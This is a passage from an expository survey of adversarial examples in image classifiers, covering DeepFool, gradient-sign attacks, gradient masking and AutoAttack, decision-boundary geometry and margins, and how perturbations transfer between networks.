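The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. For the cat picture, the cat score is 1 above dog and 4 above ship. If the lead over dog falls by 2 per unit of distance and the lead over ship by 10, the boundary with dog is 0.5 away and the one with ship is 0.4 away. DeepFool would move the picture towards ship, but the gradient of the softmax loss would still point mainly towards dog because ship has so little weight in it.

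DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image vector's length on a CIFAR-10 network with an 11.5% error rate, and 0.27% and 0.19% on two ImageNet networks. The algorithm usually needed fewer than three steps. It would need only one if the scores were exactly linear, so the linear approximation is close but not perfect at this scale.

The fast gradient sign method needed perturbations about five times as long as DeepFool's on the same CIFAR-10 network. That comparison makes the sign method look worse than it is, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured Euclidean length, which the method isn't designed to minimise, and used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. In the ℓ∞ norm, the sign method needed changes between 1.9 and 3 times as large as DeepFool's across four networks.

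### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. If an image has n pixel values and the weights have average magnitude m, a sign step shifts a linear score by ε · m · n. This shift grows with n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Engineers prefer ReLU and maxout networks, which consist of linear pieces, because they are easy to train, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this linearity also makes them easy to attack.

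"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives three kinds of evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. First, a single step based on a linear approximation of the loss fooled many different networks. Second, as a digit moved further along the sign of the loss gradient, its class scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes ε. This is evidence against the earlier idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. Third, a radial basis function network, which is highly confident only near particular points in the input space, misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network. The radial basis function network is also a much weaker classifier in general, so it isn't a practical alternative.

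*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. It describes a method that finds exactly where a ReLU network passes from one linear piece to the next along a line. The original images and their adversarial examples lay on different pieces, and the path in the gradient-sign direction crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that these results falsify the assumption behind the explanation.

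If the path from an image to its adversarial example crosses several linear pieces of the network, the strict version of the linear explanation, in which both points share one piece, is false. But the path can cross hundreds of pieces whose slopes hardly differ, and the sign step only requires the slope to stay roughly the same along the path. Measurements of curvature around real images are therefore more relevant than the number of pieces crossed.

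More seriously, the argument leaves out the size of the score. If the classifier with weights of size 0.01 gives a uniform grey image a score of zero, then an image that is 0.25 brighter than this grey wherever the weight is positive, and 0.25 darker wherever it is negative, scores 0.01 × 3,072 × 0.25 = 7.7. The sign step can remove only an eighth of that. Adding pixels doesn't help the attacker here, because the score and the shift both grow in proportion to the number of pixels. Linearity in many dimensions makes a classifier fragile only if its weights match the real differences between the classes poorly, which Tanay and Griffin describe as a tilted boundary, so that the images have low scores relative to the size of the weights.

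### Larger images

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected Goodfellow and colleagues' estimate of how fragility grows with image size. The shift ε · m · n grows in proportion to n only if the weights stay the same size as n grows. Engineers normally choose initial weights of typical size 1/√n for a neuron with n inputs, so that the scale of its output doesn't depend on n. The shift then grows like √n. For one such neuron and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 1.4 with 3,072 inputs and about 9.7 with the 150,528 inputs of a typical ImageNet picture.

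Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same rule holds at initialisation for many ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of how their layers connect. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet18, or training, so they also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network on each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the sum of the absolute values in the loss gradient grew in proportion to √d, making it about eight times as large at 256 pixels per side as at 32.

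The enlarged images contain the same information as the originals, so the data can't be responsible for the difference. Shafahi and colleagues' result for enlarged MNIST supports this. The best achievable robustness, measured per pixel, stays constant when pixels are copied, but ordinary training doesn't reach it.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks in different ways and found that the average size of the loss gradient predicted almost exactly how often an attack succeeded. This is good evidence that gradient size explains most of the networks' vulnerability to small changes. The attack changed pixel values by at most 0.5% of their range, a sixth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so the result is weaker evidence about larger changes.

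They also found that during training, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. They suggest that away from the training images, networks may revert to the steep slopes they had at the start of training, which resembles the effect of leftover initial weights.

### One step is enough in random networks

A series of theorems shows how fragile networks are before any training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the network that Melamed and colleagues used, with all its weights still at their random initial values. For an input of length √d, they proved three things that hold with high probability:

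- The score is of order 1.
- The length of its gradient is also of order 1.
- The gradient barely changes within any distance much smaller than √d.

By the distance formula, the distance to the boundary is then of order 1, a tiny fraction of the input's length √d, and a single gradient step crosses it. For a wide ReLU network, the typical score and the length of the gradient are both about 0.7. With d = 3,072, the distance is below 0.67, or about 1.2% of the input's length, for half of all random choices of the weights.

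The score is small because a ReLU network without offsets satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x) · x, and the gradient of a random network points in an almost random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to x, so the product is about ‖∇f‖ · ‖x‖/√d. Dividing by ‖∇f‖ gives a distance to the decision boundary of about ‖x‖/√d. Bubeck and colleagues add that, for ReLU networks, a step along the sum of all the neurons' input weights, each multiplied by its output weight, works for almost any input, so the attacker doesn't need the gradient at x.

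Their proof for ReLU requires more neurons than input dimensions, but not exponentially many. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. The number of layers has to be limited because, as they also proved, a random network with enough layers computes an almost constant function, so no small change to the input can flip its output. Their main proof assumes a minimum width so large that no real network would qualify if the proof's unspecified constants had ordinary values. However, Bubeck and colleagues observed the effect in experiments with deeper random networks.

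Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed the upper limit on network width and allowed almost any activation function. They could do this because their proof needs the score to be nearly linear only along the gradient, the one direction in which the attack moves, whereas earlier proofs showed that it is nearly linear everywhere around the input.

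All of these theorems are about random, untrained networks. Such networks' labels are meaningless, so reversing one is not an error, and the results concern sensitivity rather than accuracy. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and remain fragile for the same reason. The theorems do establish that training begins with a boundary close to almost every input, which is consistent with the short distances that Shamir and colleagues measured in an untrained ResNet50. To make a network robust, training must therefore push the boundary away, but it can reach a low training loss without doing so.

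### When the gradient misleads

A gradient attack can fail even when the boundary is close. Suppose the correct class's lead is 1 − 2s + 3s² after a distance s along the direction of steepest descent. The distance formula predicts a crossing at s = 0.5, but the lead falls only to 0.67, at s = 1/3, and then rises again, so no step in this direction changes the label. The boundary may still be close in another direction, and a method that recomputes the gradient along the way has a good chance of finding it. This kind of curvature affects real networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets the sign step failed to fool a network on some images, however large they made ε. Bubeck and colleagues recount that networks trained against one-step attacks resist those attacks but still fail against attacks with several steps.

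Saturation is a purely numerical problem. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, all the weights p_i in the formula for the loss gradient are almost zero. A sign step still works with a very small gradient because it ignores the gradient's size. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds the confidence in the correct class to exactly 1 when its lead is above about 17, and rounds the confidences in the other classes to exactly 0 when the lead is above about 104. The gradient is then zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

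*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that a gradient attack can fail even when the decision boundary is close to the image. In a published CIFAR-10 defence, the loss gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Croce and Hein then divided all the class scores by constants of up to 1,000. This doesn't change any labels, because the highest score stays the highest, but the same attack then fooled the network far more often.

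Researchers call such effects gradient masking or gradient obfuscation, and some defences cause them by adding an operation that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 levels, which are 17 steps apart on the scale from 0 to 255. A tiny change in a pixel nearly always leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But an attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding did not exist and then change each value by 8 steps. If the pixel values are evenly spread, 8 out of 17 of them jump to the next level and change by 17 steps, while the rest don't change. The average change that reaches the network is still 8 steps, so in the linear example the score still shifts by about 0.96, and the defence has hardly moved the boundary.

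Real defences that mask gradients have failed in much the same way. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues (2018) broke all the leading defences of this type by replacing the masked gradients with approximations from differentiable networks. The malware detectors of Biggio and colleagues, whose scores were flat, are an earlier case.

A simple way to check an attack is to give it a very large budget. With ε = 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the classifier must give them all the same label. The CIFAR-10 test set has equal numbers of all ten classes, so no classifier can then be right more than 10% of the time. An attack that leaves accuracy above 10% has failed.

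### How AutoAttack tests for masking

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid these failures without user tuning. It combines four attacks with different weaknesses and counts an image as robustly classified only if all four fail on it.

The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and goes back to the best point so far.

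The second attack uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form it equals

−(f_y − f_j) / (f_(1) − f_(3)),

where f_j is the highest score of any wrong class, and f_(1) and f_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For the cat picture this is −(3 − 2)/(3 + 1) = −0.25. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 would make the softmax loss and its gradient vanish, but this ratio would still be −0.25. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of it and runs it against nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.

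The third attack, FAB, searches for the shortest perturbation, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that move the network's scores closer to a misclassification. If it fools a network on images where the gradient attacks failed, gradient masking is the likely reason they failed.

The choice of loss and step size matters even among gradient attacks. On 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, the best ordinary version of PGD with the softmax loss left an average accuracy of 54.84%, while the self-adjusting version with the new loss left 48.53%. Croce and Hein then ran all of AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than 10%. Some of those papers had tried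 to follow published guidelines for testing defences.

When a defence appears robust because gradients fail, the usual explanation is that the attack searched poorly, but a flat score can also mean that the boundary is far away. AutoAttack can't prove that no perturbation exists, and Croce and Hein call it a minimal test. This uncertainty doesn't matter for ordinary networks, because AutoAttack succeeds against them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard 28-layer network that correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, but none of them under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

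## What measurements show about boundaries around real images

When a small change to an image succeeds as an attack, it shows that the boundary is close to the image in at least one direction. The boundary might be close in only that direction or in many. Researchers have measured its distance in many directions around real images and estimated how widely each class region extends through the input space.

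### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and searched for the shortest perturbation that changed each image's label. They then searched among perturbations at right angles to the first, then among those at right angles to the first two, and so on, stopping at 50 directions. They kept every altered image within the valid range of pixel values. The search found all 50 directions for every image. The measured distances to the boundary are upper bounds, because the search can miss a shorter perturbation.

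They compared two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which uses perturbed images with their original labels. Its perturbations had ℓ2 length up to 0.5. The table restates their results as the number of images, out of 100, that kept their label after a move of a given length.

| Length of move (ℓ2) | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
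|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

For the ordinary network, the boundary was within 0.25 (half the usual ℓ2 budget) of 98 images in the first direction and 89 in the tenth. The distance kept growing up to the 50th direction, but more and more slowly, and people could hardly see even the 50th perturbation. For one image, the average distance to the boundary in random directions within the 50-dimensional subspace was only 0.093. A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, gave almost the same distances after ordinary training.

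Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and reduced the number of directions in which a short move crosses it. A move of length 1 in the first direction still changed the label of 60 images, but the same move in the tenth direction changed only 19.

The distances grew much faster on MNIST, although Paiton and colleagues describe their results as consistent across datasets. An ordinary MNIST network was 1.8% accurate after a move of length 2 in the first direction, 48% in the third and 94% in the ninth. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. One likely reason is that most MNIST pixels are already black or white, so an attacker can only lighten the black ones and darken the white ones. It is therefore well established that CIFAR-10 images have many directions in which the boundary is close, but not that every kind of image does.

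### Pockets and spikes

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets. In 2019, Yu and colleagues proposed that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. If either explanation were right, an attacker would have to choose the direction of a change precisely, because neighbouring directions would miss the pocket or protrusion.

To test this, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within each subspace and looked for the boundary along each one. At least 40% of these directions crossed the ordinary network's boundary before any pixel value left its valid range. The distance to the boundary varied little between directions and grew smoothly as the subspace gained dimensions, though in a few cases the boundary was much further away between the original directions than along them.

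To produce this result, wrong labels must occupy a broad part of the subspace rather than isolated pockets. Suppose each of the 50 directions led to its own pocket, and each pocket covered every direction within 45 degrees of it. Together the pockets would cover only about two in ten million of the directions in the subspace, so 100 random directions would almost certainly miss them all.

The averages exclude directions that reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range, possibly up to 60% of all directions. So the boundary is close in a large share of the subspace, but not everywhere. Some misses are expected, because half of all directions point away from a flat boundary on one side of an image.

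The subspace also has only 50 of the input space's 3,072 dimensions, so about an eighth of a random perturbation's length lies within it. These measurements are therefore compatible with random noise having a weak effect.

### Curvature

A single flat boundary would not fit these distances. If ten perturbations at right angles to each other all reach a flat boundary within 0.25, its nearest point is at most 0.25/√10, or 0.079, away. For at least 43 of the 100 images, the ordinary network's boundary was within 0.25 in all ten directions, but the shortest perturbation found was longer than 0.1. The search may often have missed the shortest perturbation by a wide margin. Otherwise, the boundary bends around the image or consists of several surfaces that belong to different rival classes.

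Paiton and colleagues directly measured how much the boundaries bend. The curvature of a surface in a given direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best, so a sphere of radius 2 has a curvature of 0.5 in every direction. A boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of a set of directions at right angles to each other. Computing them requires smooth scores, which ReLU networks don't have, so they trained networks with a smooth alternative called ELU. Their formula was accurate to within rounding error when tested on spheres, whose curvature is known, while two formulas from earlier work were not.

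The measurements cover ten boundary points for each of 50 images. At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. For the ordinary network, it tended to bend away on average. The boundary curved much more within the subspaces of short perturbations than within random subspaces. It also curved more near adversarial examples than where it separates two test images. These results refine an earlier finding by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Frossard and Soatto (2017) that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and curved in only a few.

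Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it farther from the images. Flatness alone therefore doesn't make a network fragile, which weakens the argument that networks are fragile because they are too linear. It doesn't settle the argument, because a boundary can be flat even if the scores on either side change non-linearly.

The researchers also recorded which wrong class each of the 50 perturbations led to. They measured the spread with entropy, which is zero if all the perturbations lead to one class and highest if they are divided evenly among the classes. On ResNet-50, the average entropy was 1.52 after ordinary training and 1.70 after adversarial training, and it increased for eight of the ten classes. On the larger network, it rose only from 1.59 to 1.66 and increased for six classes. Paiton and colleagues infer that after adversarial training, the classes nearest to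 an image depend less on similarity in meaning, but the small change on the larger network makes this conclusion tentative.

### How widely a class region spreads

Distances from test images to the boundary describe it only near real data. Salvatore and colleagues instead studied a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, which is the set of all inputs, anywhere in the cube of possible images, that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence.

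To sample it, they started from an image of random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels along the gradient of the chosen class's log-confidence until the confidence passed 90%. They collected up to a million such samples and measured their spread with the participation ratio:

(λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + … + λ_D²)

D is the number of input dimensions, and the λ's are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 100. If one of those 100 directions has 99 times the variance of each of the other 99, the ratio falls to about 4.

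The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for samples from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real images of one class. A second measure estimates dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal in high dimensions. It gave about 20 dimensions for real images and at least 500 for the network's samples. The second figure is only a lower bound because the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension.

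The gap was even wider for larger images. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images of one class. CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions, had similarly high values whether the text prompt described a bedroom or was a meaningless string of letters.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that class regions fill so much of the input space that every image lies close to all of them. They consider this the fundamental cause of adversarial examples.

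### What the starting noise contributes

These figures depend strongly on the sampling method. Pure noise varies equally in all directions, so its true participation ratio is D. With N samples, the measured value is about D/(1 + D/N). A million samples of noise would give about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 131,000 at ImageNet's, almost exactly the values measured for the ordinary networks.

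Other measurements in the same paper fit this explanation. The variances of the ordinary network's samples cluster around 0.1, close to the 0.083 of uniform noise, and the samples have the flat frequency spectrum of noise. Gradient ascent evidently moves the samples so little before reaching 90% confidence that they keep nearly all of the noise's spread.

The participation ratio of 3,060 thus implies that almost every noise image is close to an input the network confidently classifies as a cat, and likewise for each of the other classes. Noise images have no correct label, but their closeness to every class is another form of the fragility that the theory is meant to explain, so it can't also be an independent cause.

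The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across the 3,072 dimensions, which is different from a region's dimension in the usual geometric sense. Because a network's scores are continuous, every 90% region has some volume and so has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust.

### The ellipsoid model

To explain why a high-dimensional class region would be close to every image, Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model. The class region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point in the cube, and the image is another random point. The expected squared distance between them is about

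(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

The squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d directions, so the full difference remains in those directions, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid extends towards the image, so only the distance beyond its radius remains.

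For ellipsoids with radii between 6 and 30 in a 3,072-dimensional space, the squared distance falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid is low-dimensional to about 50 when it has all 3,072 dimensions, so the distance falls from about 22 to about 7.

However, most of that fall depends on the large radii. If every radius is 1, the formula gives a squared distance of 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 468 for a 3,072-dimensional one, so the extra dimensions hardly matter. Even the distance of 7 is 14 times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The model illustrates how a wide region in many dimensions can come closer to a random point, but it doesn't explain boundaries as close as those Paiton and colleagues measured.

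### Eighteen networks compared

If widely spread class regions cause fragility, those of more robust networks should be less spread out. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them trained to resist attacks. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell, although none of the training methods aimed to reduce it. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of real images. The squared distance from random noise to the class regions rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from real images were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern.

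Classes differed greatly within a single network. The paper compares samples from four networks, and in the most robust one, people could recognise samples from the deer, dog and horse regions, which had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. Samples from most other class regions looked like noise.

The relationship is a correlation, and robust training changes many properties of a network at once. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so at least one of its class regions was still spread almost as widely as noise. Moderate robustness therefore doesn't require a large reduction in every class region.

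The fixed confidence threshold also complicates the comparison. Ordinary networks often give more than 95% confidence to test images that they classify correctly, but robust networks give only 60% to 70%. The 90% region of a robust network therefore leaves out many ordinary pictures of the class. Dividing all of a network's scores by a constant greater than 1 would shrink its 90% regions without moving the boundary or changing its robustness.

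The participation ratio and the distance from noise are also not independent, because the further gradient ascent has to move a noise image, the more the network can change the spread of the final samples. A fairer test would sample class regions from several starting distributions, or train networks to reduce the spread and then measure their robustness.

### Margins in informative directions

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) studied how the distance to the boundary depends on what the training images contain. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, they restricted DeepFool to chosen sets of directions and measured the shortest successful perturbation within each set.

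The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions. The classes differed in only one direction, and the other 99 contained random noise. A network with ten hidden layers had a median margin of 2.5 in the informative direction and 12.4 in the directions perpendicular to it. A linear classifier trained on the same data had margins of 2.5 and 38. Both classifiers responded mainly to the informative direction, but neither ignored the rest completely, because some noise always happens to match the labels when the number of examples is finite.

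For real images, the researchers divided the input space by frequency. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies describe fine patterns that change from pixel to pixel. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the margins were much more even across frequencies.

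Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested whether the data or the network design caused this pattern by swapping the low and high frequencies in every image and training new networks on the altered images. For MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, although the new margins did not exactly mirror the original ones. The pattern therefore came mainly from the data.

They then removed the higher frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping only the lowest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 frequencies. A network trained on these filtered images had large margins in the directions that no longer contained information, and it still labelled about 90% of the original test images correctly. A network trained on the original images was 93% accurate on the original test images but only 27% accurate on filtered ones, so it had relied heavily on fine patterns.

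### How this fits the off-manifold account

Melamed and colleagues proved that random initial weights can leave a network sensitive to directions in which the data never vary. The experiment with filtered images seems to show the opposite, since the network became less sensitive to those directions.

One explanation is regularisation, which Melamed and colleagues identified as a remedy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ2 penalty on the weights. At their settings, the penalty would shrink a weight that receives no other updates to less than a thousandth of its initial value, so the theorem's leftover weights would have almost disappeared.

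Regularisation may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers trained a network on the original images and then on filtered ones for a few more epochs at a low learning rate, it also lost its sensitivity to high frequencies. Even smooth images can change the small filters in these convolutional networks, so the experiment limits how widely the theorem applies but doesn't contradict it.

The results for the original CIFAR-10 images fit boundary tilting better. High frequencies contribute little to the variance of photographs, but the network used them because they helped it predict the labels. So a direction can lead away from an approximate data manifold and still contain information about the class. The MNIST and ImageNet results are harder to explain with a simple off-manifold account, because the margins were smallest at low frequencies, where images vary most.

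Measurements by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues support the claim that margins are generally smaller in informative directions. They don't establish the researchers' stronger conclusion, that networks create boundaries only where they find informative features. Even directions with large margins had a boundary, and each frequency band combines many directions that might behave differently.

### A small feature can replace a wide margin

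Some informative directions offer larger margins than others, and training can produce a boundary along one with a small margin. In another artificial dataset, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues gave the network two ways to separate the classes. Along one direction, groups of positive and negative examples alternated, with neighbouring groups 10 apart, so a boundary between each pair could stay 5 away from the examples. Along a second direction, a single flat boundary could separate the classes, but they made the gap between the classes very small.

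When the examples were less than 0.2 from the flat boundary, the network used the alternating groups. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the flat boundary, even though this reduced the margin to about a tenth of what the alternating groups allowed. The network was 100% accurate on test data in both cases. Different random initial weights gave the same result.

This is direct evidence that training can place a network's boundary close to the data even when a more distant one is available. The boundary's placement is also sensitive to the data, since moving the training examples by a few tenths was enough to reverse the result. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training favours boundaries that let straight lines connect examples of the same class without leaving the class region. They leave open whether other tendencies contribute.

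### How the margin changes during training

The boundary also moves during training. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Mickisch, Assion and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate the margins of 1,000 training and 1,000 test images after each epoch. Their published graphs cover MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format.

Before training, the images were very close to the boundary, as the theorems about random networks predict. Their average distance from it, the margin, jumped during the first epoch and then shrank. It fell fastest in the early epochs but kept falling when accuracy was barely improving. Training and test images had almost the same margins throughout.

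Mickisch and colleagues found evidence against two explanations for the shrinking margins. The first was overfitting, which should have made the test error rise, but the test error was still falling while the margins shrank. The second was that the networks were too small to combine accuracy with a wide margin, but the same designs kept much larger margins with adversarial training, and on MNIST the average margin even rose slightly.

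The margin's decline after the first epoch contrasts with linear classifiers, for which gradient descent eventually approaches the widest margin. The measurements may overstate the decline, because DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the margin and may work better on later versions of the network.

Shamir and colleagues saw a similar early decline in the CIFAR-10 network they tracked, but they reported no jump at the start. The timing evidently depends on the network, the data or the measurement method.

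Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that training pulls the boundary towards the misclassified images to correct them. Once the boundary passes an image, the image is classified correctly but still has a small margin, which lowers the average. They found that this can't explain the whole decline, because the margins of correctly classified images also shrank more generally.

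The link between rising accuracy and a closer boundary may hold only within a single training run. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) compared different networks by estimating the size of each network's boundary. They drew random points from a chosen region, such as the neighbourhood of the training images, and counted how many were within a small distance of the boundary. This count is roughly proportional to the boundary's surface area in that region.

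Researchers varied dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, in networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks whose boundaries had a smaller surface area were more accurate. The relationship was less consistent for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Better accuracy therefore doesn't require a larger or more complicated boundary. However, even a boundary with a small surface area can pass close to every image.

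## Why different networks share the same weak directions

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, and they may even return the same wrong class. Researchers call this transfer. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points to it as evidence that networks do not each end up with their own boundary and their own weak directions, even though training starts from random weights and many boundaries fit the same labels.

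If two networks had unrelated weak directions, a perturbation made for the first would affect the second about as little as random noise of the same length. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a step of length 1 along one random direction typically moves an image only 1/√3,072, or about 1/55, along another.

### Networks with no training images in common

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether perturbations still transfer between networks trained on different data. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained two networks on the first half, a small one with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and a larger one, and trained another network of the small design on the second half. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation that made it misclassify each test digit, then tested the altered digits on the other two networks.

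These minimal perturbations fooled the other networks on only 5% to 26% of the digits, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of about the same size. A minimal perturbation stops just past the boundary of the network under attack, so it fails if another network's boundary is even slightly further away. Szegedy and colleagues then scaled all the perturbations up to a root-mean-square change of 0.1 per pixel. Those made for the small network trained on the first half of the digits fooled the larger network trained on the same digits 98% of the time, and the small network trained on the other half 43% of the time. Random noise of this size still caused errors on less than 3% of the digits.

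Different training digits thus reduced transfer more than different layer sizes did. Perturbations made for the larger network showed the same pattern. They fooled the other network trained on the first half on 96% of digits, and the network trained on the second half on 22%. Weak directions evidently depend on the particular training images, but two networks with no training images in common still share many weak directions.

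### How close two boundaries are to each other

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured the distance between the decision boundaries of different classifiers in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier), a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST. They then moved from each test digit in three directions: towards the closest digit of another class, towards an adversarial example, and towards a random input that the classifier labelled differently. For most pairs of classifiers, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit in all three directions.

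For two neural networks, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. The attack used perturbations of length 5, more than enough to cross both. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, still too small to prevent transfer. In the adversarial directions computed for the support vector machine, the gaps to the other models' boundaries were much larger, probably because it treated each digit as a separate two-class problem.

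Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many directions two networks share. Suppose a step along the loss gradient raises the loss by five times the amount needed to change the label. A step of the same length in another direction then changes the label if it raises the loss at least one fifth as much, which requires the cosine of its angle with the gradient to be at least 1/5. At most 25 such directions can be at right angles to one another, because the squares of their cosines can't add up to more than 1, and 25 × (1/5)² = 1. Tramèr and colleagues constructed sets of such directions and tested them on MNIST.

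For two fully connected networks, an average of 44 directions fooled the first network, and 25 of those also fooled the second. A random mixture of the directions fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. For two convolutional networks, 15 directions fooled the first, and only about two of those also fooled the second. A perturbation of length 5 is large for MNIST. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, it changes each by 0.18, nearly twice as much as the lengthened perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues.

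### A perturbation made without any network

Some weak directions can be found from the data alone. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the 3s and the 7s in MNIST, then moved every digit a distance of 4 towards the opposite class, parallel to the line between the averages. People could still read the digits, though some had a faint "ghost" of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. The perturbation transfers because any accurate classifier of these digits responds to the difference between the averages. The theorem about clusters similarly predicts a shared perturbation built from the cluster centres.

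In the same paper, Tramèr and colleagues show how transfer can fail. Adversarial examples for 3s and 7s initially transferred between a linear classifier and a quadratic one, whose score can include products of two pixel values, at a rate above 60%. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two values identifies the digit perfectly, but a linear classifier can't compute a product, so the two classifiers learned different patterns from the same altered images. The quadratic classifier became vulnerable to changes in the signs of the two pixels, while the linear one was vulnerable to the usual perturbations, and neither attack transferred.

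### One perturbation for most photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation that changes the labels of most images. Their algorithm starts with no perturbation and goes through 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Whenever the perturbation fails to change a photograph's label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that does, adds this to the perturbation, and brings the total back within the size limit.

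The resulting perturbation altered each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255, yet it changed the labels that six networks gave to 50,000 new photographs in 78% to 94% of cases, depending on the network. For one of the networks, a perturbation computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one per ImageNet class, changed the labels of more than 30% of new photographs.

When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied each network's perturbation to the other five networks, it still changed between 39% and 74% of the labels. Transfer was strongest between similar designs. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in their number of layers, and each one's perturbation fooled the other on about 73% of photographs. GoogLeNet's perturbation fooled each of them on about 40%.

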